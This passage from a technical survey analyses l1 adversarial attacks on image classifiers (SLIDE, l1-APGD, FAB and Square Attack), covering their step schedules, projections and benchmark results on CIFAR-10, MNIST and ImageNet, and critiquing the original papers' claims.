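To test this, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers with five values of k, from 0.1% to 10% of the coordinates. Each run had 100 iterations, no restarts and a radius of 12. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of the classifiers. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained the classifier in the first row. The classifier in the last row, built by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, has heavily masked gradients.

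| Classifier | 0.1% (3 coordinates) | 0.3% (9) | 1% (31) | 3% (92) | 10% (307) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l2 attacks | 47.0 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 |
| Trained against l1 attacks | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Trained against l∞ attacks | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Masked gradients | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 |

On the classifier of Rice and colleagues, SLIDE is strongest at its default k of 1%. Raising k to 3% increases the measured robust accuracy by 13 percentage points, and at 10% the measured accuracy is more than twice that at the default. l1-APGD lowers robust accuracy to 27.1%, so even SLIDE's default overstates the classifier's robustness.

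The default was the best of the five settings on eight of the 12 classifiers. The best setting was 3% on three others and 0.1% on the one with masked gradients. Croce and Hein do not discuss how the results differ between the four classifiers whose training included l1 attacks and the other eight. Raising k from 1% to 3% made SLIDE stronger on three of the four, by 1.5 to 2.2 points, and weaker on the fourth, by 0.9 points. It made SLIDE weaker on each of the other eight, by 2.8 to 12.9 points. Training against l1 attacks may make it more useful to change somewhat more values per step, though four classifiers are too few to be sure.

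Changing k also changes how far each coordinate moves. At SLIDE's step length of 3.06, updating 3 coordinates moves each by about 1, the entire range of a colour value, while updating 307 moves each by 0.01. Croce and Hein do not report tuning the step length separately for each k, so unsuitable step lengths may explain some of the poor results at the smallest and largest k.

SLIDE's setting on ImageNet suggests that the right number of coordinates to change depends more on the radius than on the image size. Croce and Hein tuned k for their ImageNet tests at a radius of 60 and chose 0.1%, which is about 150 coordinates at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The random-image calculation gives about 121 for this radius. Keeping the 1% from CIFAR-10 would have changed about 1,500 coordinates in every step.

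### How l1-APGD sets its own steps

Croce and Hein had already built APGD (Auto-PGD) for l2 and l∞, which sets its step length automatically. Their l1 version also has to set k. Like SLIDE, it changes the coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts. It does not use the steepest step of Proposition 2.2 directly, because steps of about 24 coordinates would make slow progress in the about 100 iterations that an attack usually runs for. l1-APGD instead starts by changing many more coordinates per step and reduces the number as it goes.

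With 100 iterations on a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 12, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at a point in the allowed set S. Set k to 20% of the coordinates, which is 614, and the step length η to 12.
2. In each iteration, compute the gradient and find the k coordinates where it is largest in absolute value. Move each of them by η/k in the direction of its gradient's sign, then apply the exact projection onto S. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far, x_best.
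3. After every 4 iterations, count the coordinates in which x_best differs from the original image. Set the new k to that count divided by 1.5.
4. At the same check, compare the new k with the old one. If it is at least 95% of the old k, divide η by 1.5, but never let it fall below 1.2. If it is smaller than that, set η back to 12 and continue from x_best.

In symbols, with k as a share of the d coordinates, the two rules are

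k_new = ‖x_best − x‖₀ / (1.5 · d)

η_new = max(η / 1.5, ε / 10) if k_new / k_old ≥ 0.95, and η_new = ε otherwise.

The first steps change many coordinates slightly. A step of length 12 divided among 614 coordinates moves each by about 0.02, or five levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Later steps concentrate on fewer coordinates. If k stops falling, the step length drops from 12 to 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 and finally 1.2 over six checks, or 24 iterations.

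Only the projection can make the perturbation sparser, since a gradient step alone does not return a coordinate exactly to its original value. Suppose x_best uses the budget of 12 by changing each of 240 coordinates by 0.05. The new k is 160. If the old k was 200, the new one is 80% of it, so the attack sets the step length to 12 and continues from x_best. Suppose the next step pushes 160 of the 240 coordinates further in the direction they have already moved. It adds 12/160 = 0.075 to each, which brings the total change to 24, twice the budget. If no coordinate reaches a pixel limit, the exact projection subtracts 0.05 from every change. The 80 coordinates that the step left alone return to their original values, and the other 160 keep a change of 0.075.

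The same step at the shortest length, 1.2, would add only 0.0075 to each of the 160 coordinates. The projection would then subtract 0.005 from all 240 changes, leaving 160 of them at 0.0525 and 80 at 0.045, so no coordinate would drop out. A long step can thus replace many of the perturbed coordinates, while a short one mostly shifts budget among them.

This fits the reasons Croce and Hein give for their rule. If the best perturbation has stopped getting sparser, its number of changed coordinates is probably close to optimal, and long steps are more likely to overshoot than to help. If it is still getting sparser, the narrower updates can reach parts of S that the wider ones could not, so long steps are worth trying again. Returning to x_best starts this new search from the best point the attack has found.

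Towards the end of a run, updates change about 24 coordinates on average, twice the radius, although the exact number varies between classifiers. The attack is not designed to reach this number. Since k is two thirds of the number of coordinates that x_best changes, the best perturbations by then change about 36. This is the best evidence that the random-image calculation is a useful guide to real attacks, despite its assumptions.

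The gap between checks is 4% of the total number of iterations, rounded up, so the schedule adapts to the length of the run. With 25 iterations, the attack checks after every one. Croce and Hein compared runs of 10, 25, 50 and 100 iterations. The longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first, since they spent more time on wide updates, but they ended with a higher loss.

Croce and Hein call the attack parameter-free, meaning that the user has nothing to tune, but they chose its constants themselves, including the initial k of 20%, the divisor of 1.5 and the threshold of 95%. For adversarial training, where the attack had only 10 steps, they started with a k of 5% instead of 20%.

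### Starting with a larger radius

The version so far keeps every point within the radius of 12. Croce and Hein call it single-ε l1-APGD. Their multi-ε version, which they use in their main comparisons, first searches at larger radii and then tightens the limit. With 100 iterations and a target radius of 12, it has three phases:

| Phase | Radius | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 |
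| 3 | 12 | 40 |

Each phase runs l1-APGD within the box and its own radius. Between phases, the attack projects the result onto the next phase's smaller allowed set and continues from there.

An attack that stays within the radius of 12 may need many iterations to reach the low-dimensional faces of S, where Croce and Hein expect the highest losses. With a radius of 36, the same points lie well inside the l1 ball, so the budget no longer restricts the attack's movement around them. The projection at the end of a phase then removes the smallest changes first and keeps part of the larger ones.

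The first two phases use 60 iterations that could have searched the target set itself. Points from these phases are usually too far from the original image to count as successes, even if the classifier gets them wrong. In Croce and Hein's tests on two classifiers, however, the multi-ε version did better than the single-ε version with the same total of 100 iterations. Its third phase began at points with a high loss and overtook the other PGD attacks within a few steps.

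### Fewer steps, stronger attacks

Even the single-ε version reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in 25 steps than SLIDE or the attack of Maini and colleagues did in 100. Croce and Hein used the same two classifiers for this comparison as in their projection tests. The older attacks tended to level off early, so more iterations would probably not have helped them much.

The extra bookkeeping costs little. On 1,000 images and a mid-sized network, 100 iterations took about 25 seconds for SLIDE and 27 for l1-APGD.

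A stricter test uses SLIDE's best k for each classifier, chosen after running all five settings. A single run of multi-ε l1-APGD still gave a lower robust accuracy on 11 of the 12 classifiers, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The gap was 1.4 to 3.1 points on the classifiers trained with l1 attacks and at least 4.9 points on the other seven.

Tuning a fixed k was not enough for SLIDE to match l1-APGD in these results. How much of l1-APGD's lead comes from adjusting k is unclear, because the attack also uses the exact projection, a variable step length and the two phases at larger radii. Croce and Hein did not test a version that had all three but kept k fixed.

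The exception was the classifier with masked gradients. l1-APGD reduced its robust accuracy to 41.4%, but four of the five SLIDE settings reduced it further, the best to 28.2%. SLIDE also grew steadily stronger on this classifier as k fell, perhaps because larger changes to a few coordinates can carry the input past the region where the gradients are misleading.

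## FAB: searching along the decision boundary for the smallest change

l1-APGD takes a radius as given and looks for the highest loss within it. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, which is the minimum-norm problem. It is a white-box attack and needs gradients at every iteration, but it does not maximise a loss. It uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the decision boundary lies, moves to that estimate, and then follows the boundary towards the original image. The estimate determines how far to move, so there is no step length to tune.

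One run of FAB tests the classifier at every radius. If it finds changes of size 4, 9 and 15 for three correctly classified images, the classifier withstands the attack on two of them at radius 5 and on one at radius 12. PGD needs a separate run for each radius. The code that Croce and Hein released with FAB does have a radius setting, but it only controls where random restarts begin.

### One iteration under l1

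Let x be the original image, y its correct class and x⁽ᵗ⁾ the point that the attack has reached. For each wrong class j, let h_j(z) = f_j(z) − f_y(z), the score of class j minus that of the correct class. It is negative where the correct class is ahead of j and zero on the boundary between the two. An iteration has five steps:

1. For each wrong class j, compute h_j(x⁽ᵗ⁾) and the gradient w_j of h_j at x⁽ᵗ⁾. These give a flat approximation of the boundary, the set of points z with h_j(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + ⟨w_j, z − x⁽ᵗ⁾⟩ = 0.
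2. Choose the class whose flat boundary is nearest. Under l1, the distance is |h_j(x⁽ᵗ⁾)| divided by the largest absolute entry of w_j.
3. Find the point on that flat boundary, inside the box, that is nearest to x⁽ᵗ⁾ in l1 distance. Call the change that leads there δ. Do the same from the original image x, and call that change δ_orig.
4. Make both changes slightly longer, average the two resulting points, and clip the average to the box.
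5. If the classifier gets the new point wrong, save the point if it is the closest to x so far. Then move it a tenth of the way back to x.

The distance in step 2 is how far the coordinate with the largest entry must move to close the score gap on its own. Moving only that coordinate gives the smallest l1 change that closes the gap. With a gap of 0.6 and a largest entry of 4, the distance is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15.

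The flat approximation is often very good close to x⁽ᵗ⁾. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear within small regions, so the approximation is exact until the image leaves the region containing x⁽ᵗ⁾.

### Reaching a flat boundary inside the box

Suppose an image has two coordinates, x = (0.9, 0.5), and the flat boundary is the line 4z₁ + 2z₂ = 5.2. At x the left side is 4.6, so the attack has to raise it by 0.6 to reach the boundary. Increasing the first coordinate by one unit raises the left side by 4, and increasing the second by one unit raises it by 2.

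If pixel values had no limits, the attack would raise the first coordinate by 0.15, to 1.05. That is not a valid value, and clipping it to 1.0 leaves the image short of the boundary. The exact projection raises the first coordinate by 0.1, to its maximum of 1.0, which gains 0.4. It then raises the second coordinate by 0.1 to gain the remaining 0.2.

| Method | Result | 4z₁ + 2z₂ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
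| Ignore the box | (1.05, 0.5) | 5.2 | 0.15 |
| Ignore the box, then clip | (1.0, 0.5) | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| Exact projection inside the box | (1.0, 0.6) | 5.2 | 0.20 |

In general, let w be the gradient for the chosen class, D the score gap to close, γ_i the room in the helpful direction and b_i the size of the change to coordinate i. The problem is

minimise Σ b_i subject to Σ |w_i| b_i = D and 0 ≤ b_i ≤ γ_i for every i.

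This projection finds the smallest l1 change that achieves a fixed gain, whereas the steepest step in the previous section finds the largest gain for a fixed l1 change. The same ordering solves both problems, for the same reason. The projection moves the coordinate with the largest |w_i| to its limit first, then continues down the list. The last coordinate moves only as far as needed to reach the required gain.

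Every coordinate that the projection changes therefore ends at 0 or 1, except possibly the last. The attack library Torchattacks finds that last coordinate by sorting the gradient entries, adding up what each coordinate can contribute, and searching for the point where the running total closes the gap. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* had already shown that such projections take O(d log d) time.

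Sometimes no point in the box reaches the flat boundary. FAB then moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to the limit that brings the image closer, ending at the corner of the box nearest the boundary. The next iteration approximates the boundary again at that corner.

Step 2 ignores the box when it chooses a class, so it can choose the wrong one. In the example above, the estimated distance is 0.15, but the actual distance inside the box is 0.20. Suppose another class has a gap of 0.48 and a gradient of (1, 3). Its estimated distance is 0.16, which is also its actual distance because the second coordinate can change by that much without leaving the box. FAB would choose the first class although the second is closer.

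### Pulling the search towards the original image

An attack that always moves to the boundary point nearest to x⁽ᵗ⁾ will find a wrong class, but nothing draws it towards the original image. FAB's other projection, from x, gives the boundary point that would be best if the flat approximation were exact everywhere. The approximation comes from the gradient at x⁽ᵗ⁾, however, and may be poor near x. FAB therefore gives this point only a small weight:

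α = min( ‖δ‖₁ / (‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ_orig‖₁), α_max )

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( (1 − α)(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η δ) + α(x + η δ_orig) )

Croce and Hein set the cap α_max to 0.1 and the overshoot η to 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for all three norms. The overshoot makes each change 5% longer than the approximation requires, which they found helps the attack cross the real boundary. Because the approximate boundary is flat, when both projections reach it, every average of them does too, and the average also stays inside the box.

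In a two-dimensional example, the original image is (0.2, 0.3), the current point is (0.6, 0.3) and the flat boundary is 2z₁ + 4z₂ = 2.8. The l1 distance to the boundary is 0.1 from the current point and 0.3 from the original. The formula gives 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which is above the cap of 0.1, so α = 0.1.

| Point | Coordinates | l1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary point nearest to the current point | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 |
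| Boundary point nearest to the original | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | (0.56, 0.42) | 0.48 |
| Weighted average with overshoot | (0.56, 0.426) | 0.486 |
| After the step back | (0.524, 0.413) | 0.437 |

If the classifier misclassifies the overshot point, FAB records 0.486 as the size of a successful change. It then steps back by multiplying the whole perturbation by β = 0.9. The new point is on the correct side again, just short of the boundary. If the boundary stays flat, the next iteration's weighted average, before the overshoot, lies 0.45 from the original, compared with 0.48 this time. Repeating this brings the search closer to the minimum of 0.30.

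After a step back, roughly a tenth of the original score gap remains. Without the cap, the formula then gives a weight just below 0.1, about 0.08 in this example. The cap matters more when the current point's distance to the boundary is large relative to the original image's, as it can be at the start of a restart or where the boundary bends.

### The final search and random restarts

The best point at the end of a run, x_out, usually lies slightly beyond the boundary. FAB shortens the perturbation with a search along the straight line between x_out and x. If h is the score difference for the class that the classifier assigns to x_out, then h is positive at x_out and negative at x, so it must be zero somewhere in between. FAB estimates where by treating h as linear:

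x_temp = x_out − [ h(x_out) / (h(x_out) − h(x)) ] · (x_out − x)

If h is 0.2 at x_out and −1.8 at x, the fraction is 0.1 and the estimate x_temp lies a tenth of the way from x_out to x. (The paper prints a plus sign between the two score differences, which would give −0.125 here and move the point away from the original.) If x_temp is still on the wrong side of the boundary, it replaces x_out. Otherwise it replaces x as the other end of the line. FAB does this three times, which takes three forward passes.

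In the two-coordinate example with x = (0.9, 0.5), the first iteration overshoots to (1.0, 0.605), a change of 0.205. The final search reduces the change to about 0.2016, close to the true minimum of 0.2. It cannot reach the minimum because it only scales the perturbation down, without redistributing it between coordinates.

Croce and Hein also tried running the search every time FAB found a misclassified point. This did not improve the results beyond the normal variation between random restarts. The FAB code in Torchattacks and AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks that includes FAB) does not include the three-step search.

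The first run starts at the original image and involves no randomness. Each later run starts at a random point whose distance from the original is half that of the best perturbation so far, or half the preset radius if that is smaller. AutoAttack's code simplifies this by always starting later runs at half the preset radius and skipping images for which an earlier run found a change within that radius. This saves time when measuring only robust accuracy at one radius, but FAB then stops searching for the smallest change to the skipped images.

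An l1 random start changes every coordinate a little. At radius 12, AutoAttack's code spreads a total change of 6 over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, an average of about 0.002 per coordinate, or half a level on the 0-to-255 scale. This hardly alters the picture, but it can change which coordinates have the largest gradients, and therefore which ones FAB changes first.

### What FAB adds to DeepFool

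DeepFool also works with flat approximations of the boundary, but it differs from FAB in three ways, according to Croce and Hein:

- It projects without regard to the box and then clips.
- It gives the original image no weight after the start, which corresponds to α = 0.
- It stops at the first misclassified point, with no step back, final search or restart.

Stopping early suits DeepFool's purpose, which is to find some adversarial example quickly.

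Clipping can stop an l1 version of DeepFool from reaching the boundary. In the example with the boundary 4z₁ + 2z₂ = 5.2, the attack raises the first coordinate to 1.05 and clips it to 1.0, which leaves a gap of 0.2. If the gradient is the same at the new point, the first coordinate still has the largest entry, so the attack raises it and clips it again without making progress. This may be why Modas and colleagues found that clipping at every iteration did not fix the l1 version of DeepFool. FAB avoids this problem because its projection moves on to the next coordinate. It still clips after the overshoot, but that removes at most the small excess.

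Croce and Hein tested FAB's other additions under l∞, on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Even without the step back, giving weight to the original image improved on DeepFool. With the step back, capping that weight at 0.1 gave a stronger attack than capping it at 0, and 100 restarts strengthened it further. They did not report the same test for l1, where the exact projection probably matters more.

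### The cost of all the gradients, and the targeted form

Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass for each iteration of FAB. The backward pass and one forward pass compute the gradient, and the other forward pass checks whether the new point is misclassified. PGD needs only two passes per iteration, so they gave it 1.5 times as many iterations in their comparisons. On large networks, the projections take little computation compared with the passes.

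The count of one backward pass per iteration is too low for the standard form of FAB, which needs a gradient for every class. Torchattacks computes these gradients in a loop with one backward pass per class, so each iteration takes ten passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Memory use also grows with the number of classes. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 coordinates, so storing its gradients for 1,000 classes takes about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes in 32-bit precision.

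Targeted FAB avoids this by fixing one wrong class t for the whole run. It needs only the gradient of f_t − f_y, so the amount of computation per iteration does not depend on the number of classes. The target only determines which boundary the attack approaches, and any misclassification counts as a success. FAB runs separately for each of the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

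By default, AutoAttack's code runs targeted FAB on nine target classes, with 100 iterations for each. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class, so the attack tries even the boundaries that the estimated distances rank too low. On ImageNet, it leaves out 990 of the 999 wrong classes.

Croce and Hein tested targeted and standard FAB on more than 50 published defences, using l∞ and l2 perturbations. Targeted FAB almost always gave a lower robust accuracy than the standard form on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, while the standard form was almost always better on MNIST.

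### Why larger logits do not mislead FAB

Very large logits can stop PGD, but multiplying all the logits by the same positive number has no effect on FAB. Replacing the classifier f with a·f, for any a > 0, multiplies every h_j and every gradient w_j by a.

- The estimated distance to class j becomes a|h_j| / (a · max_i |w_ji|). The a cancels, so FAB chooses the same class.
- The flat boundary becomes the set where a · (h_j(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + ⟨w_j, z − x⁽ᵗ⁾⟩) = 0. This is the same set of points, so both projections and the weight α are unchanged.
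- The classifier makes the same decisions, so FAB saves the same points and steps back at the same times. The fraction in the final search is also a ratio of score differences, in which a cancels.

If two runs begin at the same point, all their later points therefore agree as well.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. FAB can tolerate much larger logits than PGD because it works with differences between logits and never computes the exponentials in the cross-entropy loss. But scaling the logits down far enough would stop the Torchattacks implementation, because its l1 projection leaves a coordinate unchanged if the corresponding gradient entry is below 10⁻⁸.

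A CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues shows how much the scale can matter. They had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% for one of their networks, which they trained with a new loss function and no adversarial training. Croce and Hein attacked it at an l∞ radius of 8/255, with these results:

| Attack | Step length | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
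| PGD on the original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD on logits divided by one million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD on logits divided by one million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB on the original logits | none | 0.3% |

The network had almost no robustness, which PGD revealed after Croce and Hein rescaled the logits and chose a good step length. FAB revealed it without either adjustment. The test used the l∞ norm, but the proof of scale invariance also holds for l1.

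FAB depends on the direction of the gradient and not on its size, so scaling the gradient does not affect it. A gradient that points the wrong way still misleads FAB, as it would any gradient attack, so Croce and Hein's
claim that FAB's reliance on direction protects it from gradient masking is too broad. Targeted FAB later barely reduced the accuracy of the classifier of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, whose gradients mislead in this way.

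### FAB against the l1 attacks of 2020

Croce and Hein compared FAB under l1 with SparseFool, EAD and a version of PGD on six classifiers, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one classifier was trained normally, one adversarially against l∞ attacks and one adversarially against l2 attacks. They measured each classifier's robust accuracy on 1,000 test images at five radii, for a total of 30 cases.

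| Attack | Average robust accuracy | Largest gap to the best attack, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 64.5% | 95.9 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 49.5% | 74.0 |
| EAD | 35.8% | 58.4 |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 33.3% | 21.8 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 29.5% | 1.6 |

FAB with 100 restarts had the lowest average and was never more than 1.6 points behind the best attack. But about 93% of its lead over EAD comes from one classifier, the MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks. Without that classifier, the averages are 32.06% for FAB and 32.56% for EAD.

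Tramèr and Boneh had found that MNIST classifiers trained against l∞ attacks mask their gradients for attacks in other norms. They also note that thresholding the pixels, which turns each one pure black or white, works well as an l∞ defence on MNIST. A network that learns something similar would have almost no gradient in a pixel until the change is large enough to cross the threshold. A change that large is easily within an l1 attack's budget, but the attack may not find it.

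At a radius of 10 on this classifier, PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 70.3% and EAD left 27.4%. A single run of FAB did worse than EAD, leaving 49.3%, but 100 restarts reduced this to 2.4%. FAB's success here therefore depended heavily on restarts, and its first run missed harmful changes for almost half the images. Restarts alone were not enough, since PGD also had 100.

On CIFAR-10, FAB and EAD both left an average robust accuracy of 21.5% over the three classifiers and five radii. FAB did better on the normally trained classifier at four of the five radii, and EAD did slightly better at every radius on the classifier trained against l∞ attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy of the l∞-trained classifier, in per cent.

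| Attack | ε = 5 | ε = 8.75 | ε = 12.5 | ε = 16.25 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 57.8 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.2 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
| EAD | 36.8 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| FAB, 1 run | 43.1 | 25.7 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 37.9 | 20.2 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

With 100 restarts, FAB matched EAD but took more than three times as long. Croce and Hein list 12,093 seconds for FAB and 3,398 for EAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds, about a third of EAD's time, and left the three CIFAR-10 classifiers with an average accuracy of 23.0%, within 1.6 points of EAD's result.

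PGD took 70,110 seconds under l1 because it had to run separately for each of the five radii. That is about 14,000 seconds per radius, close to the time FAB takes with 100 restarts. So FAB is much faster for computing a whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, but not for a single radius. Croce and Hein point out that PGD could save time by skipping images it has already broken at a smaller radius.

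### A weak version of PGD as the baseline

PGD's results in the table stop improving at about 33%, even though the other attacks show that harmful changes exist for nearly every image at the largest radius. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. At a radius of 20, using 100 restarts instead of a single run only lowered PGD's result from 32.9% to 32.8%.

The baseline's settings probably explain part of this. Croce and Hein wrote their own version of PGD with the gradient step of Tramèr and Boneh, but on CIFAR-10 it changed 10% of the coordinates per step instead of SLIDE's usual 1%. In their later tests, the same increase made SLIDE far weaker on a different classifier trained against l∞ attacks. For the 2020 baseline, they chose a step length of half the radius by a grid search that did not vary the share of coordinates.

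They do not state which projection the baseline used. The printed algorithm for SLIDE only projects onto the l1 ball, with no step that enforces the box. The earlier l1 attacks that Croce and Hein examined in 2021 clipped to the box afterwards, so the baseline probably did the same, but this is a guess.

If it did, the effect on CIFAR-10 was probably small. A step of 6.25 divided among 307 coordinates moves each by only 0.02, so few go far outside the box. On MNIST the baseline changed 1% of an image's 784 coordinates, or about eight. At a radius of 10, a step of 5 moves each by about 0.6, and many MNIST pixels are already completely black or white, so clipping could have removed much more of the perturbation.

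FAB's large lead in 2020 was therefore over a poorly tuned version of PGD, and l1-APGD outperformed targeted FAB in 2021.

FAB's lead was already much smaller on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. Over three classifiers and five radii, with five restarts each, average robust accuracy was 38.1% under FAB, 40.6% under PGD and 71.3% under SparseFool. FAB gave the lowest robust accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases. PGD gave the lowest in the other three, the largest radii on the normally trained classifier, although it again changed 10% of the coordinates in every step.

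## Square Attack: random search that needs only the classifier's scores

Unlike FAB and l1-APGD, Square Attack never computes a gradient. It changes a square patch of the image at random, runs the classifier on the result, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for l2 and l∞ perturbations only. Croce and Hein adapted the l2 version to l1 in 2021.

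### Random search on the margin

Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, is one of the simplest ways to minimise a function without derivatives. Square Attack starts from a perturbed image and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a random change to a square patch of the current image.
2. Bring the changed image back into the allowed set.
3. Query the classifier and compute the margin loss.
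4. Keep the changed image if its loss is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.

The attack stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out. Each iteration costs one forward pass.

The margin loss is the score of the correct class minus the best other score:

L(z) = f_y(z) − max_{k≠y} f_k(z).

The margin loss is positive while the classifier is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative once the classifier is wrong, so Square Attack minimises its loss, whereas PGD maximises its own. If the correct class has a logit of 5.0 and the highest logit among the other classes is 3.2, the margin is 1.8. A patch that changes these logits to 4.7 and 3.3 lowers the margin to 1.4, so the attack keeps it. If the next patch changes them to 4.9 and 3.1, the margin rises back to 1.8, so the attack discards that patch.

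Square Attack builds each draw on the best image so far, rather than sampling a new random image from the allowed set each time. A single patch rarely lowers the margin by much, and most of the progress comes from many small gains.

Square Attack uses only the order of two margins, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not affect it, as with FAB, provided that the attacker sees the logits. If the attacker sees only probabilities, scaling up the logits can stall the search. For example, logits of 300 and 100 become probabilities of 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The margin is then exactly 1 before and after any modest change, so no patch counts as an improvement.

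### From large patches to small ones

The attack has one setting, the share p of the image's pixels that the first patches cover. On an image w pixels wide, these patches have sides of √(p · w²) pixels, rounded to the nearest whole number. Croce and Hein set p to 0.8 for the l1 version. On a CIFAR-10 image that gives √819.2, or about 28.6, so the first patches are 29 pixels wide.

With 10,000 queries, Square Attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of them, and it rescales these points for other budgets. Croce and Hein allow 5,000 queries, which halves the schedule:

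| Queries made | p | Side of the patch, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0125 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.00625 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 0.003125 | 3 |

The formula gives a width of 2 pixels for the last row, but the l1 version builds on the l2 version, which never uses a width below 3. A patch 29 pixels wide has only 16 possible positions in the image, so the first few queries redraw almost the whole perturbation. Nine tenths of the queries use patches at most 7 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the shrinking patches to the shrinking steps of a gradient method.

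The exact schedule seems to matter little. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, moved the halving points of the l∞ attack on an ImageNet network. Two alternative schedules needed 74 and 92 queries on average, against 78 for the original. Changing 16 squares at once instead of one raised the average to 194. (Wang's listing of the original schedule has one more halving, after 500 queries.)

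Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that the l2 attack performed about equally well on an ImageNet network for any initial p between 0.05 and 0.4. The l1 version uses an initial p of 0.8, which is outside that range.

### Why squares

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. An attacker who does not know the weights can expect the largest effect on an output by changing every pixel under the filter, so a good patch shape contains as many complete filter positions as possible.

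With 36 pixels to change and a 3 × 3 filter, the shapes compare as follows:

| Shape | Filter positions that lie entirely inside |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

Pixels scattered over the image will almost never fill a complete filter position. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest thing to it, is always best by this count. For k pixels and a filter of side s, where k is at least s², the largest possible number of positions is

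(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0),

where a is √k rounded down, b is k/a rounded down, and r = k − ab is the number of pixels left over. The argument considers only the first layer, and only an upper limit on how strongly it can respond, so it is a reason to try squares rather than a proof that they make the best attack.

The experiments support this. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the shape of the changed region and how they sampled the signs of the changes, testing each variant on 1,000 ImageNet images against a normally trained network with an l∞ radius of 0.05. Every variant fooled the network on every image within 10,000 queries, so the variants differed only in how many queries they needed.

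| Changed region | Random signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per coordinate | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per coordinate | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | 73 | 11 |

With one sign per colour, changing a square instead of scattered pixels cuts the average number of queries from 339 to 73. Rectangles of random proportions need 93, so keeping the pixels together matters more than forming an exact square.

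Using the same sign throughout a patch also helps, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. If the gradient were 1 at every pixel of a 10 × 10 patch, raising every pixel by one unit would change the loss by 100. With independent random signs, most of the pixels' effects on the loss would cancel, typically leaving a change of about 10.

The attack's success does not depend closely on the filter argument. Some networks use dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, so a solid patch no longer matches the filter's shape. On three such networks, the l∞ attack still succeeded on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries.

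### A convergence result for a simpler search

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges, assuming that the gradient of the function being minimised changes smoothly and that the search can move anywhere, with no radius or box constraint. The random changes must average to zero, their expected squared length must be bounded, and their component in every direction must have at least a certain average magnitude. If the step size is proportional to 1/√T for a search of T steps, the smallest expected gradient norm during the search is at most a constant divided by √T.

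A small gradient means that the search is near a stationary point of g. That point may be a poor local minimum, and the classifier may still label the image correctly there, so the result does not guarantee a successful attack.

It also does not cover Square Attack as people use it, even for l∞. With 2 × 2 patches that have one sign per colour, the second condition fails for a direction that alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. Every patch covers two +1s and two −1s in each colour, so its component in that direction is always zero. (The exponent kl in the paper's formula for this direction should be k + l.) The condition holds for squares with an independent sign for every coordinate, the variant that needed 153 queries in the table above.

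The theorem applies even less to the l1 attack, which moves budget between patches, rescales the perturbation and projects it. The proof covers none of these steps, so the evidence for the l1 version is only experimental.

### Moving an l1 budget between two windows

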